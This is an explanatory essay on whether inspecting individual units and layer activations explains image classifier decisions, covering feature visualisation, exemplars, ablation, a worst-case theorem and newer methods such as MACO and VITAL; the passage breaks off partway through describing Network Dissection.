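# Whether inspecting individual neurons and layer activations explains image classifier behaviour

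## What an image classifier computes and what an explanation of it must do

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "espresso". The best-known classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers from labelled examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers and still not know why it classified a particular photograph as "cat".

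Researchers have tried to explain classifiers by examining their internal parts. They pick one part, collect the pictures that make it respond most strongly, and give the part a name, such as "dog face". How much the name explains depends on where the part sits in the computation and what the explanation is for.

### From pixels to a class

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. The input is a colour picture, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The program lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Then it moves the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture.

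Take a single row of brightness values, 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, and a filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) and no bias. Over the flat stretches the products cancel and the result is 0. At the two positions that straddle the jump the result is 7. A jump the other way, from bright to dark, would give −7. The next step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so this filter ends up marking dark-to-light edges only. In symbols, filter k with weights w and bias b produces, at position (i, j) of a picture x,

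a_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(c, u, v) · x(c, i+u, j+v)),

where the sum runs over the colour planes c and the cells (u, v) of the filter. The resulting grid is an activation map, and each filter's map makes up one channel. Pooling then shrinks the map: max pooling keeps the largest number in each small neighbourhood, average pooling keeps the mean.

Convolution, ReLU and usually pooling together form a layer. Each layer's channels are the input grids of the next, so filters after the first layer combine patterns rather than colours. According to the beginner's account in *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), early layers pick up edges and later ones pick up more complex things such as car headlights. Fully connected layers come near the end, and each of their neurons takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer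 or one neuron of a fully connected layer, and its activation is the number, or map of numbers, it outputs for a given picture.

The final layer produces one score per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class c) = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_j).

Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels. Only the differences between logits count.

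*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network that is small by present standards. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 in its first layer. Its fifth and last convolutional layer passes 256 channels of 6 by 6 numbers, 9,216 in all, to the fully connected layers.

### A classifier with two channels

Shrink all that to something one can do by hand. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, average pooling reduces each map to a single number, and there are two classes. For a certain photograph of a cat the pooled activations are 3 and 1. The weights on the two channels are (2, −1) for cat and (0.5, 1) for dog, with no biases. Then

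cat logit = 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5,
dog logit = 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5,

and the probability of cat is e^5 / (e^5 + e^2.5), about 0.92.

The network learns those weights in training, starting from random values. The program runs a labelled picture through the network and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss here is about 0.08, but it would be about 2.6 if the label were "dog". Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the cat weight on the first channel, the rate of change is (0.924 − 1) × 3, or about −0.23, so a step size of 0.1 raises the weight from 2 to about 2.02. The filters in the earlier layers change by the same rule. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs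 in 1,000 categories, making 70 passes through them, which took around twelve days on one graphics card.

The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so no term in it rewards a channel for responding to something a person could name. If a channel does respond to such a thing, researchers have to discover that after training.

### Why researchers looked at single units

Researchers inspect individual units partly for convenience, since a unit is the smallest piece of the network with an output of its own. They also hope, as an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems describes, that early units respond to edges, middle ones to shapes and late ones to objects. If so, the network recognises things by combining simple features that people can understand.

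A famous precedent came from the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1958 began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They shone spots of light on the retina and listened for the cell to fire. Hubel (1981) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, that they had almost no success for about a month. Then, as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the apparatus, a cell fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint straight shadow cast by the edge of the slide, not to the dot, and only when that line fell within a narrow range of orientations.

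Hubel and Wiesel published the first account the next year in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). The cells they came to call "simple" have excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, divided by straight lines. Uniform light over the whole field therefore produces no response, much like the flat stretches in the row of brightness values above. "Complex" cells respond to a line of the right orientation anywhere within their field. Hubel proposed that each complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions.

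Convolutional networks grew out of this work. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a computer model that applies a grid of weights at every location to imitate simple cells, then merges responses from neighbouring locations to imitate complex cells. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces the design from the Neocognitron to a small digit-reading network of 1989 and then to AlexNet, the eight-layer network whose 2012 results on the ImageNet photograph collection made it popular. Given these origins, it was natural to look for a unit's preferred stimulus in convolutional networks too.

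But the precedent supports less than it seems to. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that neuroscientists concentrated on single neurons partly because their recording equipment allowed little else. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit at once, read all the weights, and switch off any unit exactly. Hubel and Wiesel also worked with anaesthetised and paralysed cats, so their recordings could establish what drove a cell but not what the animal would have failed to see without it.

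### Four demands on an explanation

People want explanations of classifiers for reasons that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) found "diverse and occasionally discordant", and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, saw very little consensus on how to measure success. Eight years later the position for single units had not improved much. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, collected 19 existing methods for scoring an explanation of a unit and found no agreement on which to use. It helps to separate four things that an explanation might have to do:

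1. Describe what drives a unit, that is, which patterns in a picture make its activation high.
2. Predict the unit's activation on a new picture.
3. Predict how the classifier's output changes when someone changes the unit's activation.
4. Hold for other networks trained on the same task, for example from a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data).

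Oikarinen and colleagues define precisely the difference between predicting a unit's activations and predicting its effects. An input-based explanation approximates the function from a picture to the unit's activation. An output-based explanation approximates the function from the unit's activation to the network's output, with the other units in the layer held at their values for that picture. They consider the two equally important and think an ideal explanation would cover both, though their tests cover only input-based explanations. *ADAG* (2026), a tool for language models, uses one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and a separate prompt to describe the continuations to which the neuron contributes.

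Suppose a researcher collects exemplars for the first of the two channels (real images from a dataset that activate it strongly), or synthesises a picture by activation maximisation, changing an image step by step so that the activation rises. If every picture shows pointed ears, "pointed ears" correctly describes what drove the channel in those pictures. It does not establish how the channel responds to a fox, or to a picket fence if the dataset had no fences. A description can also be too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that activates on pets and six test pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" is true of every picture that activates the unit, but using it to predict activations would give the wrong answer for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

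Now suppose the researcher has solved the prediction problem. The second channel responds to collars, and the researcher can predict its activation on any photograph exactly. For this cat, the researcher correctly predicts an activation of 1. What happens to the classifier's answer if the researcher sets that channel to zero? Researchers call this operation ablation, and we can calculate its effect in this example.

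| Change to the network | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| First channel (ears) set to 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Second channel (collars) set to 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.99 |

The collar channel is active on a photograph of a cat and counts against "cat", which could not be inferred from the fact that it detects collars or from its activation of 1. If a third channel had weight 1 for both classes and an activation of 10, it would raise both logits by 10 and leave the probability at 0.92. Knowing everything that drives that channel would not help explain the choice between cat and dog. Lindsay cites work showing a milder form of this in real networks, where a unit's role in classifying a category was not tightly correlated with how strongly it responded to that category.

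The effect of changing one channel also depends on the other channels in the layer. Reducing the ear channel from 3 to 2 lowers the probability of cat from 0.92 to 0.73. On a photograph with no collar, where the second channel is at zero, the same change lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.95. So a correct answer about one picture may not hold for another.

It works the other way round as well. From the weights alone, somebody who has never seen a picture can say that removing the ear channel lowers the cat logit by twice whatever its activation was. That is a perfectly good prediction about effects from a person with no idea what the channel responds to. (Further down in a network it is harder, because later filters and ReLUs come between the unit and the logits.)

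A second network could have a first channel that outputs the sum of the ear and collar responses and a second channel that outputs the collar response alone. On the same photograph the activations are 4 and 1. With weights (2, −3) for cat and (0.5, 0.5) for dog, the logits are again 5 and 2.5. They equal the first network's logits on every picture, so no test that only compares answers could distinguish the two classifiers. But "pointed ears" does not correctly describe the second network's first channel, and setting that channel to zero reduces the probability of cat to 0.03, compared with 0.12 in the first network. One possible source of such mixed channels is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes more patterns than it has units, so that patterns share units. A 2016 comparison of networks trained from different seeds suggests that something similar happens in practice. According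 to Barrett and colleagues' summary, the individual neurons differed, but groups of them covered overlapping sets of patterns.

Whether an explanation should meet this last demand depends on its purpose. An engineer repairing one classifier needs to explain only that classifier. Someone who claims that networks in general recognise cats by their ears needs evidence from more than one trained network.

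### Explaining a unit and explaining a decision

An explanation of a unit covers its behaviour over all pictures, while an explanation of a decision covers all the units that mattered for one picture. In the example, the cat score exceeds the dog score by 2.5. The ear channel contributes (2 − 0.5) × 3 = 4.5 to that margin, and the collar channel contributes (−1 − 1) × 1 = −2. These two contributions completely account for the decision at the level of the last layer, even if neither channel has a name.

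Zeiler and Fergus showed that a network's most active channel can respond to a different part of a picture from the one the classification depends on. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded two things at each position: the probability of the correct class, and the activation of whichever channel in the top convolutional layer had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third picture, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the classification depended on the dog. They attributed the mismatch to the classifier's use of many channels at once. Three hand-picked photographs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are enough to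 show that the most active unit alone cannot be relied on to explain a decision.

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's decision by checking whether it helps people predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which used text and tabular data rather than images, asked people to predict either the output on a new input (forward simulation) or the output after a change to an input they had already seen (counterfactual simulation). Participants' ratings of the explanations' quality did not predict how much the explanations helped them with the counterfactual task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which studies language models, has the predictor answer first without the explanation and then with it. This comparison also makes sense for image classifiers, because most people can guess without an explanation that a photograph of a cat will be classified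 as "cat", and an explanation deserves credit only for improving on such guesses.

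## Pictures of what a unit or layer responds to

To find out what activates a unit, researchers usually look at dataset images that activate it strongly, or generate synthetic images that do. Both methods leave the researcher a good deal of choice about how the pictures turn out, and neither shows what the unit responds to at lower activations.

### Exemplars and projections back to pixels

To collect exemplars, a program runs every picture in a dataset through the network, records the unit's highest activation on each one and sorts the results. For a convolutional channel, the position of the peak in the activation map also identifies the patch of the picture that produced it. Zeiler and Fergus displayed nine such patches per channel for their 2013 network, using the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They preferred nine patches to one because the differences among them show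 what the channel is insensitive to. If nine dogs' faces have different colours and point in different directions, colour and direction have little effect on that channel's activation, at least near the top of its range.

A patch contains many things, but the channel may respond to only one of them. To identify it, Zeiler and Fergus projected each activation back to pixels by running the network's operations in reverse from that activation alone. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background and left out the objects in front of it.

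The row of brightness values used earlier, 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, illustrates the procedure. The filter (−1, 0, 1) produces the activation map 0, 7, 7, 0. Max pooling over pairs reduces this to 7, 7, and the program records the position of each maximum. To project the first 7 back, the program sets the other 7 to zero. Unpooling returns the first 7 to its recorded position and fills the rest with zeros, giving 0, 7, 0, 0. The ReLU changes nothing here. The reversed filter then spreads the 7 over the three pixels that produced it, in proportion to the filter's weights. The result, 0, −7, 0, 7, 0, 0, is darker on the left and lighter on the right, but it doesn't show the actual brightness levels. In a deep network, the program repeats these steps for every layer back to the input.

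Because the noted positions belong to one particular photograph, the projection always resembles a piece of that photograph. It therefore cannot show a pattern that the channel would respond to but that no photograph in the dataset contains. With this method, Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and the third to textures such as mesh and lettering. The fourth layer responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses. The experiment with the sliding grey square also tested the projections. When the square covered the region shown in a channel's projection, the channel's activity dropped sharply, so in those examples the projection had shown the part of the picture that the channel was responding to.

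### Activation maximisation

The calculation that trains a network can also produce a picture. This time the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation works out how the unit's activation a(x) changes with each pixel of the picture x, and the program moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∇a(x).

The gradient ∇a(x) is the list of those rates of change, and η is the step size. The program usually starts from random noise and repeats the step several hundred times.

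For a picture of two pixels, a unit with weights (3, 4), no bias and no ReLU has the activation a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) for every picture, so the activation would keep rising if nothing limited the pixels. In this example the picture, treated as an arrow from the origin, may have a length of at most 1. At the starting picture (1, 0), the activation is 3. A step with η = 0.1 gives (1.3, 0.4), which is too long, and dividing it by its length of 1.36 gives (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. A second step gives (0.88, 0.48) and an activation of 4.56. The steps converge on (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. This is the maximum, because the activation equals 5 times the picture's length times the cosine of the angle between the picture and the weights, and both the length and the cosine are at most 1.

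So the best picture is the weight vector divided by its length. Given only the picture (0.6, 0.8) and its activation of 5, a reader can multiply them to recover the weights (3, 4) and then predict the unit's activation on any picture exactly. If all units were like this, one visualisation per unit would be enough.

A unit deep in a classifier is not linear, so its gradient changes from picture to picture, and gradient ascent can end at different peaks from different starting points. Zeiler and Fergus objected in 2013 that the method needs a careful choice of starting picture and gives no information about what the unit ignores. A more immediate problem is that the method usually raises the activation by producing noise in which people can recognise nothing.

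The standard remedies appear in a review of earlier work by Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. One is to subtract a penalty for unnatural pictures, so that the program looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where R is the regulariser and λ sets how much it counts. A common regulariser is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9 has a total variation of 7, while 2, 9, 2, 9, 2, 9 has 35, so the penalty discourages flicker. But a completely flat row has a total variation of zero, which means that the penalty works against genuine edges too. Blurring the picture after every step has the same drawback.

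Another remedy is for the program to adjust waves instead of pixels. Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies, which the Fourier transform computes from the pixels. The program can amplify the low frequencies so that broad shapes form more readily than speckle.

Random transformations also help. At each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly and maximises the average activation over such changes. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place scores poorly on this average. Fel and colleagues report that the best-known version of the method, which Chris Olah and two co-authors published in 2017, used at least a dozen transformations for the networks of its day. They add that no number of transformations produced readable pictures for newer designs.

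Making the pictures recognisable lowers the activation they produce. Fel and colleagues made pictures for the class logits of FlexiViT, a vision transformer (a network that cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw on information from the others). When they removed the random transformations from the 2017 method, the logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4, but the pictures became less like photographs on both of their measures. A recognisable visualisation therefore falls somewhat short of the maximum activation, and the researcher decides how far. The researcher also sets the number of steps by judgement. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues normally used 512 steps, but for one set of pictures they chose the number that gave the best-looking results, noting that there is no principled way to set it.

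The most lifelike pictures come from a generator, a separate network trained to produce realistic images. The program searches the generator's outputs for one that activates the unit. Fel and colleagues reject this approach because nobody can tell which details of the picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

### Pictures of a whole layer

A layer may have hundreds of channels, which is too many to look at one picture for each. The simplest way to display a whole layer is to show its activation maps for one photograph, drawn in grey with bright spots where a channel is active. These maps show where in the photograph each channel responds, but not what it responds to.

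Inversion treats the layer as a whole. The program records the layer's activations f(x₀) on a photograph x₀ and then adjusts a new picture x until its activations match, for example by minimising ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖² + λR(x). The layer has kept the features that the new picture reproduces correctly. The edge filter gives the same activation map, 0, 7, 7, 0, for the rows 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9 and 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 7, so inversion could return either row. The filter keeps the jump and discards the overall brightness. Fel and colleagues inverted the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer to see which parts of a photograph it retains. The regulariser R determines how the new picture fills in details that the layer has discarded.

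An activation atlas extends the idea from one photograph to a large collection. A program runs each photograph through the network and records the layer's activations at one position, as a list with one number per channel. It arranges the lists on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, divides the plane into a grid and averages the lists in each cell. Activation maximisation then produces one picture per cell, optimised for the averaged list instead of a single channel. The atlas gives a quick overview of the patterns a layer distinguishes. But a plane can preserve only some of the distances between lists of several hundred numbers, and the average of two unlike lists may not correspond to any photograph.

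### What the strongest pictures leave out

Nine exemplars out of 50,000 photographs are the top 0.02 per cent. The unit's other activations also affect the classification, since the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight. A channel whose nine strongest patches are all dogs' faces could respond half as strongly to cats, teddy bears or some carpets without any change to those nine patches.

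Showing every picture above a lower threshold does not fully solve this. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that high activations are rare, so the pictures that pass a high threshold tend to cluster just above it. A small shift in the threshold can then replace many of them, and the unit may appear to respond to something else.

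The pictures that activate a unit most also fail to show concepts whose absence activates it. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a given picture, if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative weight on an earlier unit that detects the concept, plus some other source of positive activation. Their example is telling an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel, where it helps to check that the spaniel's features are missing.

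Suppose a unit computes 2 × (reddish fur) − 3 × (spaniel's snout) and then applies a ReLU. With a fur value of 2 and no snout, its activation is 4. A faint snout with a value of 1 reduces that to 1, and a clear one with a value of 2 reduces it to zero. The exemplars and the synthetic picture will all have reddish fur and no snout. But a unit that computes only 2 × (reddish fur) can produce exactly the same pictures, so nobody could tell from them that a snout lowers the first unit's activation.

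Hesse and colleagues propose also making a picture that minimises the activation. This requires the value before the ReLU, because afterwards a strongly suppressed unit and one that doesn't respond both have an activation of zero. Olah and his co-authors had already tried minimisation in 2017, but Hesse and colleagues argue that nobody had connected it with absent concepts. Hesse's group tested the idea on a small hand-built network modelled on a motion detector in the fruit fly's visual system. One of its outputs adds rightward motion and subtracts leftward motion. The inputs that produced the lowest activations for this output showed that leftward motion suppresses it, while those that produced the highest activations did not.

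That test shows that minimisation can find an absence the experimenters put there. Hesse and colleagues also report that such absences are common and that classifiers trained on ImageNet use them. But their definition counts any decrease on any one picture, and almost every unit with a negative weight will meet that condition for at least one, so the size of the decrease is more informative than the number of units that qualify.

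### Whether the network processes synthetic images like photographs

A synthetic picture might activate a unit by a route that photographs never use. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this in Inception-V1, a mid-2010s ImageNet classifier. They used the units of the last layer because each is meant to detect a known class, such as cats. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each with the 2017 method, and checked whether these activate the earlier layers in the same way as photographs of the class.

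The researchers measured this layer by layer with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the layer's activations for each of two pictures from lowest to highest and compares the two orders. The correlation is 1 if the orders agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Raw correlations are hard to interpret because any two pictures have something in common, so the researchers rescaled them to make the average for photographs of the same class 1 and the average for photographs of different classes 0. Suppose the average correlation in some layer is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.22 between photographs and visualisations of the same class. The rescaled value for the visualisations is then (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

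The rescaled similarity was low through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and increased in the last third. In many of the layers where it was low, photographs of cats were about as similar to the cat visualisation as to photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizzas. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all the photographs of different classes would take 1,800 years, so they made only a sample of the comparisons.

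One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the visualisations failed because they look unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two reference values with photographs from other collections, including one that contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in those collections still produced much more similar activations than visualisations and ImageNet photographs did. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the visualisations may differ from the training data far more than those photographs do.

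Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, but their measurement does not support so strong a claim. The correlation covers every activation in a layer, more than 800,000 in the largest, and weights them equally whether or not they affect the class. A cat visualisation could activate all the units that matter for "cat" and still have a low similarity because it lacks the sofas and indoor lighting common in photographs of cats. The check does show that, for ten classes of one network, these pictures put most of the network into a state unlike the one photographs produce, which is a good reason not to rely on the pictures alone.

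A visualisation can pass the check and still suggest the wrong explanation. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside exemplars, which pass automatically because they are photographs. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations change completely while its accuracy stays almost the same.

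### What the extremes of a function reveal

Better pictures of the inputs that most and least activate a unit would also not show how it responds to inputs in between. Suppose two units each take a single pixel value x between 0 and 1, and their activations are x and x⁹. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their best and worst pictures are identical. At x = 0.8, however, the first gives 0.8 and the second about 0.13. Anyone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units, and will be wrong by at least 0.33 about one of them. They can't even tell whether the activation is nearer its maximum or its minimum.

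Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every picture, where each pixel also lies between 0 and 1. They assume the researcher knows exactly which picture gives the highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what those activations are, which is more than any real visualisation could provide. A decoder is any rule that uses this information to predict the activation on every other picture. One simple decoder always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations, so its error is never more than half the range. No decoder can guarantee a smaller error, because for every decoder and every unit there is another unit of the same type, with the same extremes, on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range for some picture.

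The proof uses a pair of functions further apart than x and x⁹. In the one-pixel case they are max(0, 2x − 1), which stays at 0 until the halfway point and then rises, and min(1, 2x), which rises until the halfway point and then stays at 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Any prediction a decoder makes there is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A network with ReLUs can easily compute both functions, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network does not help the decoder.

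The researchers then ask how much one would have to know about the unit beforehand to predict its activation. The table shows their answers for predicting it exactly, predicting it to within any chosen error, and the easier task of predicting which extreme it is nearer to.

| What is known about the unit | Can the extremes predict its activation? | Can they tell which extreme it is nearer to? |
|---|---|---|
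| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network trained to minimise its average loss | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the pixels increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards or is straight) | No | No |
| It is linear apart from a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
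| It is linear apart from a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The example illustrates the row about a known rate of change. If the activation were known never to rise faster than the pixel does, x would be the only function that goes from 0 to 1, and x⁹ would be ruled out because its slope reaches 9. Knowing that the function is convex does not separate x from x⁹, since both are convex, but it lowers the error that the theorem guarantees from half of the range to a quarter.

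Linear units with several inputs fail because of the limit on the pictures. The weights (3, 4) were easy to recover from the picture (0.6, 0.8) because the limit was different. If each pixel may be anything from 0 to 1, the weights (3, 4) and (6, 1) have the same best picture, (1, 1), with an activation of 7, and the same worst picture, (0, 0), with an activation of 0. Yet on the picture (1, 0), the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 6, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint, 3.5. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the best picture of a linear unit would reveal its weights if inputs were unlimited or a suitable regulariser were used.

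The theorem already includes the image that activates a unit least as well as the one that activates it most, so minimising the activation does not get around it, though it does help to find what suppresses the unit. Geirhos and colleagues say that the argument also extends to the five or ten strongest exemplars, since two simple functions can agree on all of those and differ widely nearby.

A worst-case result, however, does not show that typical units are unpredictable. The theorem establishes that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit, but not how often training on photographs produces one. The row about trained networks does not settle this, because the proof allows the training data to be chosen to produce the required function. Geirhos and colleagues accept the point and leave the frequency as an open problem, while noting that their counterexamples are simple functions that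 training could easily learn. They also note that people do better than chance at predicting some units from visualisations. They suggest that a person's way of reading the pictures may happen to suit those units, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance which units these are.

They found some preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. In 84 units of Inception-V1, the more sharply the gradient turned in the first steps of activation maximisation, the worse people had done at interpreting the unit, with a correlation of −0.36. A broader measure of how straight the whole path was had no relation to people's scores (0.02). The theorem rules out a guarantee that the pictures are reliable, but researchers still have to measure how often the pictures of real units mislead.

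### Keeping the pictures close to photographs

Several newer methods try to produce pictures that resemble what the network normally receives. Fel and colleagues observed that the 2017 method, applied to a vision transformer, produces pictures with far more high-frequency energy than photographs have. A picture can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its crests fall). Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet and adjusts only the phases. The resulting picture is x* = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ*)), where r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ* holds the phases that maximise the activation, and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. They based this choice on psychological experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and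 a little added noise.

Fel and colleagues used three measures to compare MACO with the 2017 method on 500 class visualisations from each of three networks (two vision transformers and a convolutional ResNet). The plausibility score is the distance between a visualisation and real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the activations that a set of synthetic pictures and a set of photographs produce in a reference network. The transferability score is the share of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class. MACO did better on all three measures. For the ResNet, its FID was only slightly better (313 against 318, where lower is better), but the VGG16 network correctly classified 90 per cent of its pictures, compared with 20 per cent for the 2017 method.

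They acknowledge that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. If a unit responds to something that photographs rarely contain, an informative picture may need frequency magnitudes unlike those of photographs. MACO cannot produce such a picture, because it keeps the magnitudes fixed. The three measures also apply only to pictures of class logits, so they do not show how well the method works for units in the middle of a network.

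*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic picture until its activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximising an activation. The reference images are random photographs of the class for a logit, and the most strongly activating patches for an inner unit. Suppose that a channel's activations at three positions are 4, 0 and 9 in the synthetic picture, and 1, 6 and 2 in a reference image. The program sorts the reference values and assigns them to the positions by rank, so the targets are 2, 1 and 6. The loss is the average squared difference, (4 + 1 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7. A picture full of repeated dogs' eyes would have high activations at too many positions, which would increase the loss. For inner units, the program also weights the earlier activations by their relevance to the chosen unit, so that grass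 does not appear in the picture for a beak detector merely because birds often stand on grass.

Their measures include whether the network itself assigns the picture to the right class. They also asked CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text, to choose the class name. These are the results for class visualisations from ResNet50, a convolutional network:

| Pictures | ResNet50 correct | FID (lower is better) | CLIP correct |
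|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion is an older method that raises the class logit while using stored statistics of real activations. It had the best FID for the convolutional networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121, but Görgün and colleagues note that it does not produce pictures of inner units. ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer, assigned 89.6 per cent of VITAL's pictures to the right class, compared with 24.9 per cent of MACO's.

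The gap is striking, but part of it is expected because VITAL is designed to reproduce the activations of real photographs of the class, and the FID measures how well it does so, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge. The CLIP result is more independent, but it tests whether a picture is recognisable as its class, not whether it describes what the unit does. Such scores also vary with the settings. ResNet50 misclassifies most of the MACO pictures meant to maximise its own logits, which is surprising because in Fel and colleagues' tests other classifiers recognised between 82 and 97 per cent of the MACO pictures from a related ResNet. For an inner unit, VITAL's reference images are the image patches that activate the unit most strongly, so the picture also omits whatever those patches leave out.

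Zhou and colleagues replace the single best picture with a sample of pictures. If p(x) is the probability of a picture among natural images and s(x) is the activation, they draw pictures with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βs(x)).

Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from natural images. If 90 per cent of natural pictures have an activation of 0, 9 per cent have 1 and 1 per cent have 2, these groups make up 74, 20 and 6 per cent of the sample with β = 1, and 13, 27 and 60 per cent with β = 3. Activation maximisation would show only the last group. A researcher can therefore vary β to see what moderate activations look like.

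In practice p(x) comes from a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step the program also adjusts the picture to raise the activation. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using directions in a learned dictionary instead of single units. The results therefore do not carry over directly to the units of a classifier. For 100 randomly chosen directions, and at similar activations, their pictures scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO. On a second quality measure they scored much better than MACO (6.8 against 4.5) but no better than a method that steers a diffusion model with text prompts. Four people and two AI systems who did not know which method had made each picture also found Zhou and colleagues' pictures the clearest.

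Fel and colleagues' objection to generators applies here too, since the diffusion model supplies much of the picture's content. Zhou and colleagues concede that a preference for natural images can favour plausible-looking content and miss unnatural-looking evidence that the classifier uses.

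## Labels for units and how they are checked

Labelling a unit by hand means looking at a set of pictures and describing what they have in common. This takes a long time for a layer of 2,048 units, and two people may describe the same pictures differently. Since 2017, researchers have written programs that label units automatically, and much of the later work has tried to measure how often the labels are wrong.

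### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from photographs in which people had already outlined and named the contents. They merged several existing collections into one, Broden, which covers objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Their program treats each convolutional unit as an attempt to outline each of 1,197 concepts and scores the attempt:

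1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, over all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values.
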